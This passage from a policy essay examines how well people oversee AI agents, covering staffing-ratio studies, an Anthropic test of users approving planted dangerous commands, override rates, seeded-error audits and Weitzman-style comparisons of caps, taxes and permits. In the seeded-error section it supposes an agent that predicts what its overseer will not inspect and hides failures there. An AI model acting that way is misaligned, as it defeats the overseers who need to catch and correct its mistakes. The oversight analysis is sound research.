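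Overseers with the same ratio can also get different results by using their time differently. Each of the invented insurer's reviewers has time to check 600 of 3,800 small claims for five minutes each, or all of them for 47 seconds each. Suppose again that reviewers catch 90 percent of mistakes in five minutes and 40 percent in 47 seconds. Five-minute checks of a random 600 claims would catch only 14 percent of all the mistakes, while 47-second checks of every claim would catch 40 percent. The longer checks would catch more only if reviewers could pick out 600 claims that contained at least 45 percent of the mistakes.

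### Anesthesiologists with several operations at once

Hospitals record how many patients each supervisor covers and what happens to the patients, so researchers can compare the two. The closest medical equivalent to an overseer ratio is in anesthesia. In the most common American arrangement, a nurse anesthetist or a trainee doctor stays with the patient throughout the operation, while one anesthesiologist directs care in several operating rooms.

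*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) analyzed 578,815 major operations at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each one was covering during each patient's surgery. They matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals, and counted deaths within 30 days and six kinds of major complication.

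| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The heaviest load in the table was associated with one more death or major complication per 145 patients than the lightest. Risk also rose faster at higher loads, by 0.19 percentage points between the first two rows and 0.50 between the last two. Waiting for help would produce this pattern, since an anesthesiologist covering four rooms is much more likely than one with fewer to be busy in one room when another needs help.

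The study can't prove that the ratio caused the difference. Anesthesiologists may cover four rooms on days when the whole hospital is short of staff, and matching can't remove every difference of that kind. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, doesn't want a ban on covering four rooms. He says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that it is possible, but only in situations that the anesthesiologists consider safe.

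*Association of ICU patient-to-clinician ratios with mortality across two US health systems* (Gershengorn, Anesi and colleagues, 2025) found no such pattern for other medical supervisors. The study covered 45,036 intensive care patients with sepsis or respiratory failure. It found no significant link between deaths and the number of patients per intensive care doctor, respiratory therapist or pharmacist. The doctors had 9.3 patients each on average. The researchers averaged the ratios over each patient's stay, which could hide the effect of a few overloaded hours.

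### California's limit on patients per nurse

Nursing provides evidence about what happens when a government imposes a ratio. Since 2004, California has limited the number of patients per hospital nurse, and the limit on general medical and surgical wards is five.

Aiken, Sloane and colleagues surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in 2006 for *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010). Nurses on medical and surgical wards had an average of 4.8 patients each in California, 6.5 in Pennsylvania and 6.8 in New Jersey. For each additional patient per nurse, surgical patients' odds of dying within 30 days were 13 percent higher in California, 10 percent higher in New Jersey and 6 percent higher in Pennsylvania. The researchers calculated that New Jersey would have had 14 percent fewer surgical deaths with California's average ratio.

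That calculation is valid only if the ratio itself saves lives. Hospitals that hire more nurses may also have better equipment and managers, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that a survey from a single year can't separate these causes.

In *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (2010), Cook, Gaynor and colleagues used the law as an experiment, since some hospitals already complied with it and others had to hire nurses. If nurses' workloads were what mattered, patients should have benefited most in the hospitals that had to hire.

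| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Average, 2000–2002 | Average, 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The law clearly changed the ratios. Cook and colleagues looked at "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a serious complication who died of it. This share fell by similar amounts in all four groups, including the one whose ratio hadn't changed. Yet when they compared hospitals in a single period, as Aiken and colleagues had, those with more patients per nurse had more of these deaths. So the same hospitals' records showed a link between ratios and deaths, but no sign that lowering the ratio by law had saved anyone.

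The estimates were imprecise, so they don't rule out an effect of the law. Cook and colleagues suggest that extra nurses may help only in combination with other things that good hospitals do. Hospitals may also have cut other staff to pay for the nurses. In the 2006 survey, 34 percent of California's nurses reported less use of unlicensed care staff since the law, and 27 percent reported less support from staff such as cleaners and clerks.

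Queensland, Australia, had better results from a similar law in 2016. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared 27 hospitals that had to follow the ratios with 28 that did not. After two years, the odds of death had fallen by 11 percent in the hospitals under the law and risen by 7 percent in the others, though that rise could be due to chance. The study followed both groups over time, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of states in one year, but the government had not chosen the hospitals at random.

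A hospital can also meet a ratio without having enough nurses. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* cites figures from 122 British hospitals, where 82 percent of wards met the recommended number of nurses per bed during the day. The hospitals were still 12 percent short of the direct nursing hours their patients needed.

### What hospital ratios imply for AI

Nurses mostly care for patients themselves, so a limit on patients per nurse resembles a limit on cars per remote driver. It is evidence that people do worse work when overloaded, but not of how well they supervise. The anesthesia study is more relevant because it concerns supervisors. The clinicians they supervise are trained, stay in the room, usually know when they are in trouble and can call for help, but an AI agent that has misread a policy may not detect that it needs help.

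The number of cases per person also differs. An anesthesiologist in the study covered at most four patients at a time, while each of the insurer's reviewers answers for 3,800 small claims a month. Copies of one AI model might also make the same mistake at the same time, which two nurse anesthetists are unlikely to do.

These differences make it hard to predict whether ratios matter more or less for AI than for anesthesia. Going from about two operations per anesthesiologist to four raised the rate of deaths and complications by only 14 percent, perhaps because the clinician in the room prevents most problems regardless of what the anesthesiologist does. An AI system with no competent person beside it might depend much more on its overseer. But if the overseer rarely notices its mistakes, reducing the number of agents per person will achieve little.

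### When mistakes are rare

Overseers of automated systems have two well-known weaknesses. They tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, and they lose vigilance when what they are looking for rarely appears. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

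A more accurate AI system may therefore have a less effective overseer, though it can still be the safer choice. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, an overseer checking 10,000 cases would miss 350 mistakes if half of the cases were wrong, and 30 if one in a hundred was. But with the more accurate system, the overseer would correct 70 percent of the mistakes instead of 93 percent, so the result would depend more on the machine's accuracy.

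Careful checking can also cost more than it saves. Suppose one small claim in 1,000 is wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each claim needs 83 hours to check them all, so the insurer pays about $3,300 to correct a $400 mistake. The insurer has little reason to discourage quick approvals unless it expects a mistake to be part of a pattern.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI also makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Machines take over the routine work that kept operators in practice, but leave them the rare emergencies for which they most need that practice. The paper describes experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

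They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine only have to judge its results, while people using an agent have to authorize actions while a plan is still running. Their case is stronger on lapses of attention than on lasting damage to skills. For skill damage, they rely partly on people's own accounts and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, a task quite different from supervising an agent.

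### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic has tested how well people oversee its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also suspected "approval fatigue", which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

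The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions.

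| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester had a single session to watch, so even a cap of one agent per person would not have prevented these failures.

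If the testers had worked as a second check behind auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that auto mode flagged as doubtful, since the testers were most alert when they had seen few requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have hurt them. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

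People paid more attention to plans than to single commands. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have contained no mistake but differed from what the user wanted. Steering Claude in this way is half of control, and auto mode can't do it, because a check for dangerous actions doesn't detect safe actions that the user didn't want.

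### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People who approve fewer actions may still be supervising. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how Claude Code's users change with experience. New users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does in response to one message.)

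Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the figures favorably, as a sign that these users have stopped checking everything and now step in when something looks wrong. A hypothetical example shows how this could improve control. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A user who approves each action by hand and catches 14 percent of the harmful ones will stop one or two. A second user ignores 900 routine actions and studies the 100 riskiest, which include eight of the harmful ones, and stops six. The second user reviews a tenth as many actions and stops about four times as many harmful ones.

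The figures fit other explanations too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in The Greek Courier's copy, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have changed the settings once they knew the product. People who approve each action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, whereas people on automatic approval have to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace rejections. Longer turns also give users more time to interrupt. jc-aiwiki reports that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, although half of all turns still lasted 45 seconds or less.

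To decide between these explanations, Anthropic would need to know what the agent would have done if nobody had interrupted it. Anthropic could let a copy of the agent continue in a sealed test environment after each interruption, then count how many copies went wrong.

### Override rates and review times

A regulator might look for a measure that firms already record. One candidate is the override rate, the fraction of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It depends on the AI as well as the reviewers:

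override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs rejected.

Three very different offices can therefore have the same override rate.

| Office | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, alert reviewers | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Poor AI, careless reviewers | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Good AI, reviewers who reject at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

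Requiring a minimum override rate would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good outputs. Changes in the rate are more informative than its level. If an insurer assigns claims at random, and reviewers override the system on 4 percent of them in the morning but 1 percent in the late afternoon, the most likely cause is fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for this kind of decline, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

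Time per case can show that a review didn't happen. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs two minutes to read a 500-word claim file, so an approval after ten seconds means the reviewer hasn't read it. But if a file stays open for ten minutes, the reviewer may simply have been away from the desk. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose comparing review time with the difficulty of the work, since reviewers who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones are probably not examining either.

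They also warn that managers could use such records to judge employees' performance, and that the measures are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. A reviewer who knew that ten-second approvals triggered an investigation could learn to wait two minutes before approving.

### Planted errors

Reid and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in the AI's output. This seeded-error test comes much closer to measuring control, because it shows whether the outcome changes when the output is wrong.

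Airports have tested baggage screeners like this for more than twenty years, with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags it, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. It also records misses. The method gives screeners practice with objects they might otherwise never see at work, and seeing threats more often should help them stay alert.

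Suppose two offices, North and South, each have 20 agents per reviewer. Each handles 10,000 cases a month, and the AI gets 100 of them wrong. A regulator plants another 100 errors in each office. North's reviewers catch 60 of the planted errors and South's catch 5. If the planted errors are typical, 40 real mistakes a month get past North's reviewers and 95 get past South's.

The ratio doesn't show this difference, and the override rate might not either. If North's reviewers reject 60 real mistakes a month and nothing else, while South's reject 5 real mistakes and 55 correct decisions, both offices override 60 decisions, not counting the planted ones.

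Changing the ratio might not help much. If South halved its load to ten agents per reviewer and its reviewers then caught twice the share of mistakes, 90 would still get through. If North doubled its load to 40 agents per reviewer and its reviewers caught a third fewer mistakes, 60 would get through. A cap of 20 agents per person would allow South's current load and forbid the larger load at North, even though North would still be much safer.

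The test doesn't show why South does so badly. Its reviewers may be tired or untrained, or the office may reward them for the number of cases they finish. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend removing such targets and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when an output is approved.

With 100 planted errors, chance could not plausibly explain the gap between the offices. North's true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent, and South's between 2 and 11 percent. Individual reviewers are harder to grade, because one who catches six of ten planted errors could have a true rate from about 26 to 88 percent.

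A fair test must also count false alarms, because reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Planting 100 errors doubles the number of mistakes at each office, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. They could become less alert if the office stopped planting errors after the inspection, so a permanent test, as at airports, gives a more accurate result. The regulator should choose the errors, since a firm that chose its own could plant obvious ones.

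Planted errors may also become less typical of the AI's real mistakes over time. Suppose half of the AI's mistakes are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, for an average of 60 percent. If the developer trains the AI on the reviewers' rejections, the easy mistakes will tend to disappear first. Reviewers would then catch closer to 30 percent of the remaining mistakes, even if they were as alert as before and still caught 60 percent of an old set of planted errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a worse version, in which training on tired reviewers' approvals rewards AI systems for confident summaries that are easy to skim. An agent that could predict what its overseer wouldn't inspect might even hide its failures there.

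Planted errors test only whether people can correct an AI system. To test whether they can steer it, a regulator could run a drill in which the insurer's claims director changes one rule in the settlement policy and an inspector counts how many claims the AI still settles under the old rule. In another drill, the regulator could order the insurer, without warning, to stop all its agents. If the reviewers took three hours to find someone with the authority to stop the agents, the AI would settle about 400 more claims, at an average of 132 small claims an hour.

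## Taxing delegation compared with capping it

A government could tax each claim an insurer gives to AI, rather than cap the number, and let the insurer choose how many to delegate. The invented insurer pays its reviewers $40 an hour, so a small claim that takes five minutes costs $3.33 to settle by hand, compared with about 11 cents using AI. The insurer saves about $3.20 on each small claim it delegates, so a tax above that amount would make human review cheaper.

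A government that knew every firm's costs and the value of human control could get the same result from a tax or a cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the government is unsure.

### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's model concerns something that society wants more of, such as clean air. Here it is the number of decisions that firms keep with people. Keeping them has a benefit *B* and a cost *C*, which is mostly the money a firm could have saved by using AI. A cap on AI fixes the number in advance. Under a tax, a firm keeps a decision with a person only if that costs less than paying the tax, so the number depends on costs that the regulator can only estimate. The tax's advantage over the cap is

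*s*² × (*B*″ + *C*″) ÷ (2 × *C*″²).

- *s*² is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the cost of keeping one more decision with a person. It measures how far the regulator's estimate tends to be off. A larger *s*² makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better.
- *C*″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as firms keep more decisions. It is positive, because firms start with the decisions that people can make cheaply.
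- *B*″ is how fast the benefit of one more human decision changes. It is negative, because each extra one adds less than the one before.

Suppose the insurer's marginal cost rises by $1 for every thousand claims it keeps with people, so *C*″ is 1, and *s*² is 2. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is then typically off by √2, or about $1.41 a claim. If costs turn out $1.41 higher than expected, the insurer responds to a tax by keeping about 1,410 fewer claims than planned. If they are lower by the same amount, it keeps about 1,410 more. This flexibility saves $1,000 a month on average.

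Missing the target also costs an average of $1,000 times the absolute value of *B*″. The tax's advantage over the cap is therefore *B*″ + 1, in thousands of dollars a month. The tax is better by $500 a month if *B*″ is −0.5, but the cap is better by $2,000 a month if *B*″ is −3.

Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't appear in the formula, because it harms both options equally. It does matter if benefits and costs rise together. After a hailstorm, reviewers are overloaded and keeping claims with them costs more. If the AI is also misreading hail claims, human judgment is worth most then, yet a fixed tax would lead the insurer to delegate more. In this example, with *B*″ at −0.5, a covariance above 0.5 between marginal benefit and marginal cost would make the cap the better choice.

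### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The formula favors a cap when going slightly too far does great damage. Weitzman gives the example of just enough pollution to make a river unfit for swimming. Human control could disappear as abruptly. An overseer's queue grows without limit once requests take up all the available time, and a power company that lays off the last engineers who can run the grid by hand may be unable to take back control.

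But this argument requires the regulator to know roughly where the threshold is. Suppose an industry will lose the ability to work without AI at some automated share between 60 and 90 percent, with every point in that range equally likely. Each extra percentage point of automation in that range then adds a one-in-thirty chance of crossing the threshold. Expected harm rises in a straight line, so *B*″ is zero and the formula favors a tax. But the formula is an approximation that holds only near the target, and a tax set much too low could let the industry reach 90 percent.

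A tax also does better when harm grows steadily and the cost of keeping people varies between firms. Firms that can keep people cheaply will do so and the rest will pay the tax, whereas a uniform cap requires the same share from every firm. With many firms, the regulator's errors about individual costs partly cancel out. If *B*″ is −3, the cap is better by 2 for a single firm, but the tax is better by 0.7 for ten firms whose costs vary independently.

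That independence is doubtful for AI, because a better model makes keeping people relatively more expensive for every firm at once. With a correlation of 0.8 between the ten firms' costs, the cap is better again, by about 1.5. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that governments whose pollution affects one another can each apply the original rule to their own costs and benefits. That result also assumes independent uncertainties, which countries using the same AI models may not have.

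Taxes work badly when marginal cost is nearly flat. If every small claim costs the insurer $3.20 more when a person handles it, a tax of $3 changes nothing and a tax of $3.50 returns all 95,000 claims to people, so a small error in the rate could determine the outcome. Weitzman thought planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantity limits, because setting prices can lead to much worse mistakes. The choice between a tax and a cap matters less if the regulator can adjust quickly, as California's emergency office could under Becker's bill.

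To estimate *B*″, a regulator could run seeded-error tests and recovery drills at firms with different levels of automation. If firms that automate up to 80 percent of their decisions can all restore human decision-making within a day, and firms above that level can't do it at all, a cap is the better choice. A steady decline in the ability to recover as automation increases would favor a tax. In the anesthesia study, risk rose throughout but faster at the heaviest workloads, a pattern between these two cases.

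To learn about costs, the regulator could watch how firms respond when AI suppliers change their prices, or try different tax rates in different regions. A tax looks better if similar firms respond very differently, and a cap looks better if they all respond in much the same way.

### Economists' estimates of the best robot tax

Economists who study robot taxes have mostly asked how to protect wages. Their starting point is a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that governments shouldn't tax goods that firms use to make other goods. Such a tax reduces total output, and the government can redistribute income in less wasteful ways. But the theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker differently, while real income taxes depend on what people earn, not the kind of work they do.

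*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one kind of work before starting their careers and can't switch. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which helps routine workers who chose before robots became cheap. The best rate in the model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after. It is zero once those workers have retired, because young people can respond to automation by learning non-routine skills. The assumption that they can respond this way is weak for AI that can do both kinds of work.

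Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how production works, though they still assume competitive firms and one income tax schedule for everyone. They use evidence on how robots have affected American wages, and their published estimate of the best tax is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*. They show that the best rate can fall as robots improve, even while inequality rises. One likely reason is that taxing a larger robot sector disrupts more production for the same effect on wages.

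Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) makes the strongest argument for discouraging automation. The United States taxes capital lightly but labor heavily, at an effective rate above 28.5 percent according to Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is hardly more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that optimal taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent and restore the right level of automation without a special tax on it. If Congress can't go that far, smaller reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, and a tax on automation would then help.

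These models measure consumption, work and inequality but place no value on human control, so their low tax rates are not evidence that a tax meant to preserve control should be low. A 5.1 percent tax on the insurer's AI would come to about half a cent per small claim, far too little to make the insurer bring back a human reviewer.

### The case against taxing AI

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes taxing AI services that people consume, but not AI that firms use to produce other things. In an example on TaxProf Blog, someone who has ChatGPT write a love letter would pay the tax, and someone who has it build an advertising campaign would not. This may be efficient, since the government can tax the advertiser's profits later. But it would be backwards as a way to preserve human control, because it would tax private letters and exempt an insurer's use of AI to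 handle claims.

In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel's argument that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. They expect a tax on AI to do much less than its supporters hope, slowing adoption without raising enough money to fix the national debt. They would rather reform capital taxation in general. Leddy also reports the Tax Foundation's warning that ending tax breaks for American data centers could drive investment overseas.

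Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to taxing compute because AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes helps them. A token tax would also treat AI that weakens human control the same as AI that supports it. If the insurer bought a second AI system to help reviewers spot wrongful refusals, the tax would apply to it at the same rate as to the system that refuses the claims.

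### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on items ranging from chips to robotaxis. The table shows the main American proposals to tax AI, its infrastructure or automation. Most of the details come from Leddy and from *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The October 2025 entry comes from the Tax Foundation.

| Who | What they would tax | Form |
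|---|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, October 2025 | Technology that automates work | Report |
| Sanders, June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, at 50 percent, to give the public shares | Bill |
| Sen. Ron Wyden, August 2026 | Data centers' gross receipts | White paper |
| Reps. Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, August 2026 | Tokens or AI sales | Bill |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas, August 2026 | Data centers' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill |
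| Bill Gates, August 2026 | Tokens and robots | Public call |
| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of DuckDuckGo | Tokens, at 10 percent | Public call |

The House referred Casar's bill to two committees in August (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

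Casar's bill would charge large AI developers 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their AI transactions, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Casar writes in The American Prospect that he wants the tax to slow job losses and pay for new jobs. The tax would do little to slow job losses at the insurer. If the supplier passed on the full 2 percent, each small claim would cost another fifth of a cent. The rate would have to be about 3,000 percent for the AI to cost as much as a reviewer.

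A tax on electricity would be just as light. The engineer whose ten weeks of work with Claude Code used an estimated 250 kilowatt-hours would owe $2.50 under Salinas's bill. These taxes might affect delegation more where AI costs nearly as much as human labor, but elsewhere they would mainly raise money.

Percentage taxes also shrink as AI gets cheaper, just as a cap stated in dollars loosens. A fixed charge per claim would not shrink.

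### What the tax collector has to measure

A tax, like a cap, needs a measurable base. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Tokens are easier to count, but the number needed for one decision varies enormously.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favors a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. The surcharge would reach a firm that buys tokens from a supplier, but not one that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax the second firm if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An insurer that dismissed 50 reviewers would presumably owe the tax, but a new insurer that had never hired any might argue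 that it had not reduced its workforce costs.

A tax can be harder to enforce than a cap. An insurer taxed on each AI decision gains from hiding every one, whereas under a cap it gains only if it would otherwise exceed the limit. Weitzman notes that inspectors sometimes find it much easier to check whether a firm has met a standard than to measure an exact amount. For example, an inspector could confirm that a power company's control room can't disconnect a city without an engineer's key, and would not need to count AI decisions. A percentage cap lacks this advantage because the inspector has to count decisions to enforce it.

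### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of delegation and lets firms buy and sell the right to delegate. Weitzman considered this better in theory than individual quotas when many firms produce the same thing. An insurer that could keep people cheaply would sell permits to one that couldn't. The regulator could also learn from the permit price what keeping people costs, which it doesn't know when it sets a tax.

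Trading permits is risky because they could go to whoever saves the most by using AI. If one permit covers one decision, the insurer would pay up to about $3.20 to delegate a small claim, but nearly $20 for a large one, which takes a reviewer half an hour. A power company that needed $200 of engineers' time to approve each shutdown could outbid the insurer for both. Expert time is expensive partly because organizations use it where mistakes are serious, so trading would tend to concentrate AI in the decisions where people most want human control.

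The regulator could weight permits by stakes, requiring more of them for more consequential decisions, but that may not be enough. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model and finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not close substitutes, even if the exchange rates reflect their expected benefits. When the benefits are independent, trading is never the best option. Keeping judges in charge of courts doesn't help a city whose engineers have forgotten how to run the power grid, so permits should not be tradable between courts and grids. Letting insurers trade permits for small claims with each other would be much safer, provided that no single insurer could buy enough to automate everything.

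### A cap with a fee for exceeding it

A regulator could also set a cap and charge firms for exceeding it, as the Oslo exchange did with its order-to-trade ratio. Suppose the insurer may delegate half its claims and pays a $5 fee for each one above that. In a normal month it saves only $3.20 by delegating a small claim, so it stays within the cap. After a hailstorm, overtime might double the cost of a reviewer's time to $6.67 a claim. The insurer would then delegate the extra claims and pay the fee instead of making customers wait or rushing its reviewers.

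The fee for each claim above the limit has to exceed what the insurer ordinarily saves by automating it. At $2 a claim, the insurer would rather pay $90,000 a month for the 45,000 claims above its limit than spend an extra $145,000 on people, so the cap would in effect become a low tax.

If there might be a dangerous threshold, the regulator could add an absolute limit at, say, 70 percent. Firms would then have some flexibility between 50 and 70 percent but could not go higher. Weitzman considered schedules with more than one price but left them out of his comparison because complicated instructions have drawbacks of their own.

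### A government that lives on AI revenue

A tax that keeps decisions with people raises little money. If the tax is $3 a claim, the insurer keeps delegating all 95,000 small claims and the government collects $285,000 a month. If the tax is $3.50 and the insurer returns those claims to people, the government collects nothing from them. A finance ministry short of money would have a reason to prefer the lower rate.

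Other groups could come to depend on the revenue too. Casar's bill would put all of it into a fund that pays for jobs through states, cities, schools, unions and nonprofits. These groups would have less to spend if firms used less AI. Sanders's bill would go further by giving the public a direct stake in AI companies' growth.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments look after people partly because they need taxpayers. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Ramzanali. If AI replaces much of that labor, the government will need to tax something else, and taxing AI would make it less dependent on workers and more dependent on AI companies. Ramzanali makes the opposite case, that governments have long used taxes to limit concentrations of economic and political power. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*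 announces a talk by Lucas Irwin on the same idea. A tax could both weaken AI companies relative to the state and give the state a reason to want them to grow.

A cap raises no revenue unless the government auctions permits or charges a fee for exceeding it. A government that preferred a tax could avoid most of the temptation to encourage automation for revenue by returning the money to firms according to how many decisions they keep with people. Insurers that delegated more than average would then pay those that delegated less, and the treasury would gain nothing from more automation.
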